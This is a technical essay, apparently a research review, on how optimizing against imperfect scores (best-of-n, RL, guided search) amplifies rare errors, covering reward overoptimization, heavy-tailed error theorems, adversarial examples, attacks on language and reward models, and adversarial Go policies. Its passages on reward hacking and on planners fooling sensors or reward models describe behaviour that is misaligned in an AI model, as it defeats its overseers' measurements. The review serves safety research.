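Systems that generate n answers and select one often use a small n. *V_1* (2026) uses 8 or 16 candidates in most of its experiments on code, mathematics and software repair. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) includes a comparison on mathematics problems with a version of best-of-64 that adds up the scores of solutions with the same answer. This version raised accuracy from 31% to 42%, but choosing the most common of 64 answers, without scores, reached 45%. For robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses up to 75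 candidate actions. The limits for a one-in-a-billion error are as follows.

| n | KL of best-of-n, at most (nats) | Error's probability after best-of-n, at most | Error's probability after any method with that KL, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 7% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 18% |
| 75 | 3.3 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 32% |
| 43,000 | 9.7 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |

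At these strengths, best-of-n is unlikely to turn a one-in-a-billion error into a practical problem, but best-of-75 can raise a one-in-a-thousand error rate to 7%. In the robot experiments, selection increasingly favored actions with inflated scores as n grew. One remedy is to choose randomly among the candidates, giving better scores higher probabilities. With some settings of this method at n = 75, the robot completed tasks safely 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the 43.8% it managed without steering. The maximum multiplier is still n, because the system can choose an error only if it is among the candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing n, or the amount of randomness, by checking a sample of results against the true reward.

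The multiplier can exceed n if later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model writes several solutions to a programming problem, judges them itself and revises them over several rounds. The total number of solutions isn't an upper limit on the multiplier here, because a mistaken verdict can affect the next revision.

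These formulas are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured how training on mathematics changed the first words of a model's answers. The probability of an opening that leads to careful reasoning rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in one model and from 0.04 to 0.58 in another. Such openings became about 5 and 15 times as common, which by the bound above took at least 0.7 and 1.2 nats. But an event with a natural probability of 0.04 can't become more than 25 times as common, so we can't infer much from these figures about how far the same training could multiply a rare error.

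Reinforcement learning barely changes most of a model's word-by-word predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained this way. Over 98% of positions in the text showed almost no change in one version, and over 83% in the other, which was trained without a KL penalty. The divergence for a whole response can still be large because it is the sum over all positions. In a response of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 2% is 100 positions, and an average of 0.1 nats at each would total 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues' smaller budget was also 10 nats, which is only about 0.04 nats per token in a conversation of 256 tokens. Anyone with access to both models can estimate the total by sampling responses from the trained one, computing ln(Q/P) for each whole response, and averaging the results.

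Many systems first train the model and then choose among its answers, so the multipliers combine. If training raises an error from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the increase accounts for less than 0.0001 nats of the total, too little to notice. Best-of-64 can then raise the error to about one in 1,600. Using the rate from before training in the best-of-n formula would give an answer 10,000 times too low.

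## When the highest scores come from measurement errors

The higher an error ranks, the more selection increases its share of the chosen plans. Mild selection may therefore find good plans while stronger selection by the same score finds mostly errors.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which high scores mislead. In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true value plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. This happens to some degree with every inexact measure. If value and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. Each score is double the expected true value, but the plan with the highest score is still the best choice.

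In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the score and the goal is different at extreme scores. One cause is a measure that was too simple from the start, as in the dose example, where the real benefit rises up to a dose of 50 and then falls. The other is a change of regime, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe with a formula in which the goal equals the score plus one constant up to some level, and the score plus a different constant above it. If the level is 4 and the constants are 0 and −10, the score matches the goal exactly in any test up to 4, but at a score of 5 the goal is −5.

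### A sensor that is wrong once in a million

In practice the two regimes usually overlap, so some high-scoring plans are good and others score high because of a sensor error. Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of plans between −1 and 1. The score equals the true value, except that in one case per million a sensor error adds 10. An optimizer accepts plans that score above a threshold.

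| Threshold | Plans accepted | False share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.07% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,000 | 3% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 780,000 | 78% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 12 | 1 in 44 million | nearly 100% | 2.4 |

The false share jumps because raising the threshold removes ordinary plans much faster than plans that fool the sensor. Nearly every plan that fools the sensor scores above 6, so moving the threshold from 3 to 6 removes almost none of them. Ordinary plans that pass become 43 times rarer between 3 and 4, 110 times rarer between 4 and 5, and 290 times rarer between 5 and 6, because the tail of a normal distribution falls faster further out. The odds of a false pass grow by the same factors, from 1 in 1,350 at a threshold of 3 to about 1,000 to 1 at a threshold of 6. The false share rises from 10% to 90% while the threshold increases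 by only 0.9.

An auditor would get little warning of this, because a set of 1,000 plans that score above 3 has about an even chance of including none that fooled the sensor.

In the last row of the table, selection starts to help again. Nearly all accepted plans now have scores inflated by the sensor error, and a threshold of 12 accepts only those whose true value is above 2. Best-of-n follows the same pattern. The average true value of the plan it returns falls from about 4.0 when n is 100,000 to 1.0 when n is 3 million, then rises to 2.5 when n is 100 million. This recovery depends on the error always being exactly 10. If errors varied widely in size, a higher threshold would mostly select plans with larger errors.

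### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues model the score as the sum of a true value V and an independent error X that varies in size. They study how the average of V among plans that score above t changes as t grows. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a. For example, a distribution in which that probability is 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

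If errors have a sufficiently light tail, such as a normal one, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold t rises, so strong selection remains useful. The average true value instead returns to its level before selection if the error is "subexponential", which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed, and the true value's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

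Suppose two independent quantities add up to 10. If both are standard normal, a 5 and a 5 are about 72 billion times as likely as a 10 and a 0. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|x|), a 10 and a 0 are 3.7 times as likely as two 5s. For a total of 100, a 100 and a 0 are 63 times as likely as two 50s. With heavy tails, an extreme total usually has a single extreme cause. If only the error has a heavy tail, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error on an ordinary plan.

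These results describe the limit of ever-stronger selection, and real optimizers may select far less strongly. The error in the one-in-a-million model never exceeds 10, so its tail is light and selection eventually helps again. But an optimizer with a threshold between 6 and 8 gains almost nothing. It would need a threshold of almost 14 to do as well as it did with a threshold of 4, and only about one plan in 18 billion scores above that threshold.

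Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive similar results for best-of-n when true values have an upper limit, as when answers are either right or wrong. With independent normal errors, the average true value climbs toward the maximum as n grows. With errors whose tail is exactly exponential, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavier tails it returns to the starting average. They also simulated best-of-n up to n = 512. With the heaviest-tailed errors, the true value rose and then fell at every level of correlation they tried. With a much milder heavy tail, it was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually fall.

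### Why a KL penalty may not prevent this

Developers rely on a KL penalty to keep a model's behavior within the range where they have some reason to trust the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution with an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the first below ε.

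The proof raises the total probability of rewards above some high level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of those rewards exceeds t. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is their original total probability. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so as t increases, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain stays at least about c.

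Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. Making them appear once in 100,000 draws adds about 15 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats from the original distribution. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, a light tail, making rewards above a million equally common would add about 10 to the average and require about 10 nats.

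For language models, the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. It doesn't assume that error and value are independent. If the true value has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the starting model can't raise that value much, so nearly all of the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that the model ends up no better than it started, though not necessarily worse.

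The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely to when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. A model can then raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme, without increasing the divergence. A bounded reward rules the problem out in theory but can introduce a different error. For example, if a trading system's reward caps how much any profit or loss counts, the system has no reason to keep a loss from growing past the cap.

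If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normally distributed both for Starling on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model and for the small model on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-reward texts, as described in the previous section, but the rewards they found were too low, given how improbable the texts were, to fit the theorem. They conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed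 too.

A sample of 16,000 texts can't rule out rare errors. If the reward model wrongly gave high scores to one text in a million, the sample would contain no such text 98% of the time, and the scores would look normal.

### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these results. It can't hold for a sensor that only reports success or failure, since the camera can wrongly show a diamond only if the diamond is gone. Graded scores may have the same problem if whatever raises the score also does harm.

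Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the dependence looks harmless. The true value is standard normal. Plans with a value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans get no error. One would expect accurate scores for the best plans to help, but a very high score now almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error. The average true value can't grow without limit, as it would if all plans had the same errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because among the mediocre plans a high score still favors those with the highest value.)

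Selection does more harm when errors are widest among the worst plans. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their spread depends on the true value, then as selection gets stronger, the true value of the selected plan approaches whichever value has the widest errors. If that value is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. This happened in their simulations by n = 512, and in one of the failing cases the score's overall ranking accuracy was still 83%.

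Stronger selection can still raise the true value when the value and the error are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a value and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among plans that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the value varies more than the error, a + c is always positive, so stronger selection keeps raising the average true value. a + c can be negative only when the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the average true value by a quarter of a point.

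Their second example combines dependence with a heavy tail. True values are positive and average 1, and large errors occur mainly when the true value is close to zero. Strong selection then drives the true value to zero, its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had called harmful cases like this "strong" Goodhart and cases where selection is merely useless "weak". The true value in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an equally large error then requires a smaller true value. At a threshold of 10, the true value averages about 0.01 if the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x², but 0.001 if it falls as 1/x³. So the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

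### Experiments with learned reward models

Observing these effects in language models requires knowing the true value of every answer, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

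The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

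Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't make the decline worse, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β to extremal Goodhart. Normally distributed, independent noise would slow the gold score's rise but couldn't make the score fall. Kwa and colleagues, whose own tests suggested light tails, think the fall comes from dependence between error and value, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in Gao's reward models. The experiment also doesn't account for errors in the gold model, which is itself a proxy for human judgment.

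The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments as the true measure. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how the true reward can fall as the proxy reward rises, even without noise or learned models. The paper studies small decision problems in which each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The true and proxy rewards each increase in one fixed direction. If these directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction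 through the interior also raises the true reward. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy reward.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to ln M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. The pattern held when a third of the comparisons had the wrong label.

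Their theory assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With a divergence of at most K nats, the true gain is then at most

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and may lower the true score. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

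### Early stopping and other regularizers

If the true score rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty gave no better result than ending training earlier, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved (d), with or without the penalty. They warn that this could change with other training settings. They also calculate that replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one k times along the way would add β·d·ln k to the gold score, if the fitted coefficients α and β stayed the same, but they didn't test this.

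You need some true scores to find the peak and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* chooses n this way, and its main theorem is that the true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point. The one-in-a-million model is a counterexample, even with true values capped at 8, because its average true value rises, falls and rises again as n increases. Gui and colleagues plot the average true value of plans at each score rank, and prove the weaker rule that best-of-n can't have more turning points than this curve. Stopping at the first decline is therefore sure to be optimal only if the curve has a single peak.

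Gui and colleagues also tested stopping on existing data, using 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each prompt. For each pairing of reward model and task, they used half of the data to check whether answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than average. If so, they chose a lower n using that half and measured the effect on the other half.

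In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most useful at n = 2 and lost 6 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start. With the worst of them, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

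In the six bad combinations, the lower n raised correctness by an average of about 9 percentage points compared with n = 32. A softer rule that picks randomly but favors higher ranks did equally well. Over all 65 combinations, either method raised correctness by less than one point. For these data, knowing which tasks needed a limit mattered more than which of the two methods was used.

Some methods try to detect the danger from scores alone, without true answers. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the top of the score distribution for each prompt. Depending on the estimate, they reweight answers as a KL penalty would, as the more cautious chi-squared penalty would, or in between. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Their scores have a maximum, and they use "heavy tail" to mean that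 many answers score close to it, so their results don't directly test the theorem about unbounded rewards.

Gui and colleagues' data give some reason for caution about using scores alone. The spread of the top scores didn't help predict which combinations needed a limit. The share of correct answers among the top scores and the reward model's overall ranking accuracy each predicted this almost perfectly. One of the three models that did harm from the start was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. Gui and colleagues didn't test Best-of-Tails itself.

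These 2026 experiments all select or reweight answers from a fixed model. Aouad and colleagues found the same growth with √(ln M) when they reweighted answers as an ideal KL-penalized training run would, but left actual training to future work. A real run changes which answers the model produces, so a stopping point found on a fixed set of answers may not apply to training.

### When stronger optimization was harmless

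Gui and colleagues found no sign of harm in 59 of the 65 combinations they tested, where answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as average. The other six were all for code, one of the five tasks. In a separate experiment, four reward models were used to choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answers. One lost 6 percentage points when given only the answers, but hiding the question in a different way produced no clear loss, so the input format may have been responsible.

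Karwowski and colleagues found that optimizing the proxy as hard as possible lowered the true reward from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. These declines were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. They generated their problems and rewards at random, so the figure doesn't predict how often such declines happen in real systems.

A finding that optimization did no harm also applies only to the amount of optimization tested. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is around 1/δ, and that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at larger n. Aouad and colleagues' evaluation used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, or about a million answers in total. If the reward model wrongly gave a high score to one answer in a million, the evaluation would contain about one such answer.

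## How guided search finds errors that random trials miss

A guided search uses each candidate's score to choose the next, so it can find errors far too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, which can correctly label a picture despite heavy random noise but mislabel it after a guided search makes a change too small to see.

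### Small changes that add up

Suppose a vault camera produces color images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3) between 0 and 1. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and reports a diamond if the total is above zero. An image of the empty pedestal scores −1,000.

If every number in the image moves by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9. If every number instead moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, nothing cancels. The total then rises by 1,505, which is 388 times as much, and the classifier reports a diamond. For n inputs with weights of equal size, this factor is √n, so larger images are more vulnerable.

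The second change is also easy to find. Someone who can see only the score can learn the sign of each weight by raising one number at a time, and 150,529 evaluations are enough to find all the signs. The gradient gives all of them at once to anyone who can compute it.

Many nonlinear networks are nearly linear over short distances. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, prove that a single step along the gradient reverses the output of a broad class of networks with random weights. As the number of inputs grows, the probability of success approaches 1 and the step becomes negligible compared with the input. Because these networks are untrained, their weakness can't come from training data.

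### The distance to a one-in-a-billion error

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to every number in an image. Suppose that all the errors near an image lie beyond a flat boundary, and that the noise crosses it once in a billion trials. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 6 standard deviations about once in a billion draws, so the boundary is about 6σ away. The full noise vector has 150,528 components, so its typical length is σ√150,528, or about 388σ, which is about 65 times the distance to the nearest error.

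Here P is the noise distribution and P(F) is one in a billion. A step of slightly more than 6σ in the right direction makes Q(F) equal to 1, but best-of-n would need hundreds of millions of noisy images for a 50% chance of finding an error.

Making the classifier more reliable under noise moves the boundary surprisingly little. At an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 2.3σ away. Cutting that rate ten-million-fold, to one in a billion, moves it only to 6σ, and a rate of one in a billion billion puts it at 8.8σ.

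The calculation depends on the boundary being flat. Suppose instead that the errors are all the images more than 392σ from the original. Noise still produces an error about once in a billion trials, because the length of the noise hardly varies, but the nearest error to the original image is now 392σ away. Even so, at least half of the noisy images lie within 6σ of an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees this for an error region of any shape with the same error rate.

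Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked whether real networks fit the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, and ImageNet, a set of larger ones. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, its distance was close to the predicted 2.3σ. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 led an ImageNet network to label a panda a miniature poodle in 0.1% of trials. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found a different error at only 0.024, so a distance calculated from the rate of one kind of error can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

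Noise tests can therefore help estimate how far away an error is, if the noise is strong enough to cause errors that a tester can count. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defenses that had made errors harder to find without removing them. None improved accuracy under noise, so a noise test would have exposed them. The one exception they found to the general pattern was a network trained to resist small chosen changes to handwritten digits. It did resist them, but it was no better under noise because its boundary didn't fit the flat model.

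### Why random tests can look so reassuring

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, studied weaker noise, only a few times as long as the smallest harmful change. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and a tester draws random changes uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

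½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

When δ is ten times ε, this is about one in ten million for an image with 3,072 numbers and about 10⁻³²⁹ for one with 150,528.

The team then tested real networks by following the gradient to look for a small harmful change to each image. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 5 or 10 times as long. For the three smaller datasets, the networks had to tell two classes apart, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. For ImageNet, the team used two existing networks with 1,000 classes.

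| Test images | Numbers per image | Images that a small chosen change could flip | Of these, flipped by random changes up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | 1.4% |

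Random changes caused more errors than the theorem alone would suggest. If each CIFAR-10 image had a single flat boundary at the distance the attack found, fewer than one image in 5,000 should have failed any of the 2,000 longer tests, but 41% did. The attack may have missed the nearest error, and overestimating the distance by a factor of two would be enough to explain the result. Even so, on the largest images, thousands of random trials usually missed an error that one gradient search had found at a tenth of the distance.

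Sutton and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, with the centers only 0.1 apart. In three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its center, so a plane halfway between the centers separates the classes with at most about two errors per million. Most points are only about 0.05 from the plane, so a push of 0.1 toward the other class changes the answer for nearly all of them. In 150,528 dimensions, a random push up to 25 times as long leads to a wrong answer at most about twice in ten million trials.

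In this model, the small margin between the data and the boundary makes the classifier accurate and also makes its weakness hard to find with random tests. The team found that if the typical margin shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, random changes still have a fixed chance of causing an error. They also added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, which hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability to deliberately chosen changes and made the networks much less accurate.

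### Fragile features and unrealistic inputs

Another explanation for adversarial examples is that a network may rely on patterns in the data, such as a faint texture, that predict the right answer in ordinary images but that an invisible change can alter. The correlation is real, but the search breaks it by altering the pattern without changing the object. Montanari and Wu, who summarize this view, point out that it is compatible with the argument from near-linearity. Their result for random networks shows that adversarial examples can exist without such patterns, but a trained network could have both weaknesses. If fragile patterns are the main cause, removing them may make the network less accurate on ordinary images, because they help predict the right answer.

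In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared ordinary errors with errors found by guided search, using an artificial visual task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, the ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found hard. The search found errors almost everywhere, and they were often obvious mistakes. When it was limited to realistic images, it found 90% fewer errors, most of them near the true boundary.

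Training on noisy images had a similar effect in their experiment but not in the CIFAR-10 tests, possibly because their data was nearly unlimited. Their result also suggests limiting a planner to realistic plans, but that requires a reliable test of realism. If the test is a learned score, the planner's search can find errors in it too.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger image models make fewer errors on difficult images, but the evidence for this comes mainly from tests without a guided search. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers tests such as random perturbations, masks and distorted photographs, so it is better evidence about P(F) than about Q(F).

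In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a gradient-guided attack needed up to 20 times as much computation to break larger Qwen2.5 language models as smaller ones, but another method needed only 2.8 times as much. The attacks succeeded about as often on large models as on small ones. Extra size may therefore protect against a searcher with limited computation but offer little protection against one that can keep searching.

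Learned reward models matter most here because they often serve as the sensor. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. Attacks that inserted sentences into an answer succeeded more often on the larger models, even though the developers had trained all three on 26 million comparisons.

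Developers can also train a model on attacks, which is called adversarial training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on text classifiers and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much, which is a smaller share of the computation used for its original training. But a 10% success rate is still high for a sensor that a planner will query many times. Canale also notes that in the study behind these data, scaling up the attack outpaced adversarial training.

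In some settings, models resist attacks better when they reason longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked before answering. When misleading text was inserted into arithmetic problems, attacks using a fixed amount of effort succeeded less often as the reasoning got longer, and their success rate eventually approached zero. More attacker effort raised the rate again. The team also asked 40 people to make o1-preview break its rules, which took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 23 at the highest.

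Longer reasoning helped little when the rule itself was ambiguous, because attackers found requests that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rule. The model also did better on altered images when it reasoned for longer, but other researchers had optimized those images against a different model. We therefore can't infer from this result how well the model would handle images optimized against it.

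Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models harder to fool, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to fool. If a reasoning model judges plans, its robustness may therefore depend on whether the planner can read its reasoning as well as its verdict.

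### How planners exploit a world model

Plans also have many components, and small changes to them can add up. A robot plan with 7 motor commands at each of 50 steps has 350 numbers, so under a linear score, an aligned change moves the predicted result about 19 times as far as a random change of the same size. This is much less than the factor of 388 for images, but a world model also feeds its own predictions back into itself, so an early prediction error can grow over the course of the plan.

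Planners can do this without gradients. In the two-room task, Tian and colleagues' planner kept the best 30 of its 300 plans after each round. If each round drew plans exactly from the best tenth of the previous round's distribution, then after nine rounds and 2,700 plans the planner would have plans from the top billionth of the original distribution. Independent sampling would need about a billion plans to find one. Real planners fall short of this, since a plan close to a good one may be bad, but the calculation shows how a few thousand evaluations can reach a region that a few thousand random plans would almost certainly miss. If errors in the world model dominate that region, more planning makes the results worse, as it eventually did in the two-room task.

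Guided search helps only when partial progress toward fooling the sensors raises a plan's score. If a plan to fool both cameras and the pressure plate scores no better than any other failure until every part is in place, keeping the best plans gives no advantage. Searching for Carmichael numbers has the same problem, because a number close to the Carmichael number 1729 is no more likely than any other to pass the Fermat test. The search is much easier when the score gives partial credit for fooling one camera.

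A test can also miss errors because its search is badly designed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes searches for sequences of board-game moves that lead a model to produce an illegal move. The search that steered directly toward illegal moves was always the most successful, usually by a wide margin. Another search chose moves to which the model assigned low probability, and it did about as well as choosing at random. Someone who had tried only that search would have greatly overestimated how well the model followed the rules.

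The advantage of a targeted search can also grow with the size of the problem. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to game-playing agents. Within a family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal was a factor of 2.2 in the smallest game (50 states) and 4.8 in the largest (5,531 states). The agents did not recover with further training.

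### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, still makes errors in situations it rarely meets. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a tree search uses these estimates to choose moves. If we treat the estimate as a sensor, a false pass is a position that the network rates as won but the program goes on to lose.

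Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. The opponents played against a fixed copy of the program and learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Since an untrained opponent would lose every game to the full program, they started against early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as they improved.

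The first opponent got KataGo to end the game too soon. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no tree search. The team then added a rule against ending the game early, and this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second opponent, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move and was stronger than the best human players. Against the original program examining ten million positions per move, it won 36 of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

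Both opponents lose to amateur Go players. A Go expert on the team learned the second strategy from game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Many players, including professionals, had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before.

### What retraining achieved

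In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% of all training games. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defenses. For the first defense, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat KataGo again, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's original design. The table gives the results of attackers trained to beat each version.

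| Version | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, with the rule against ending early | 4,096 | 96% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

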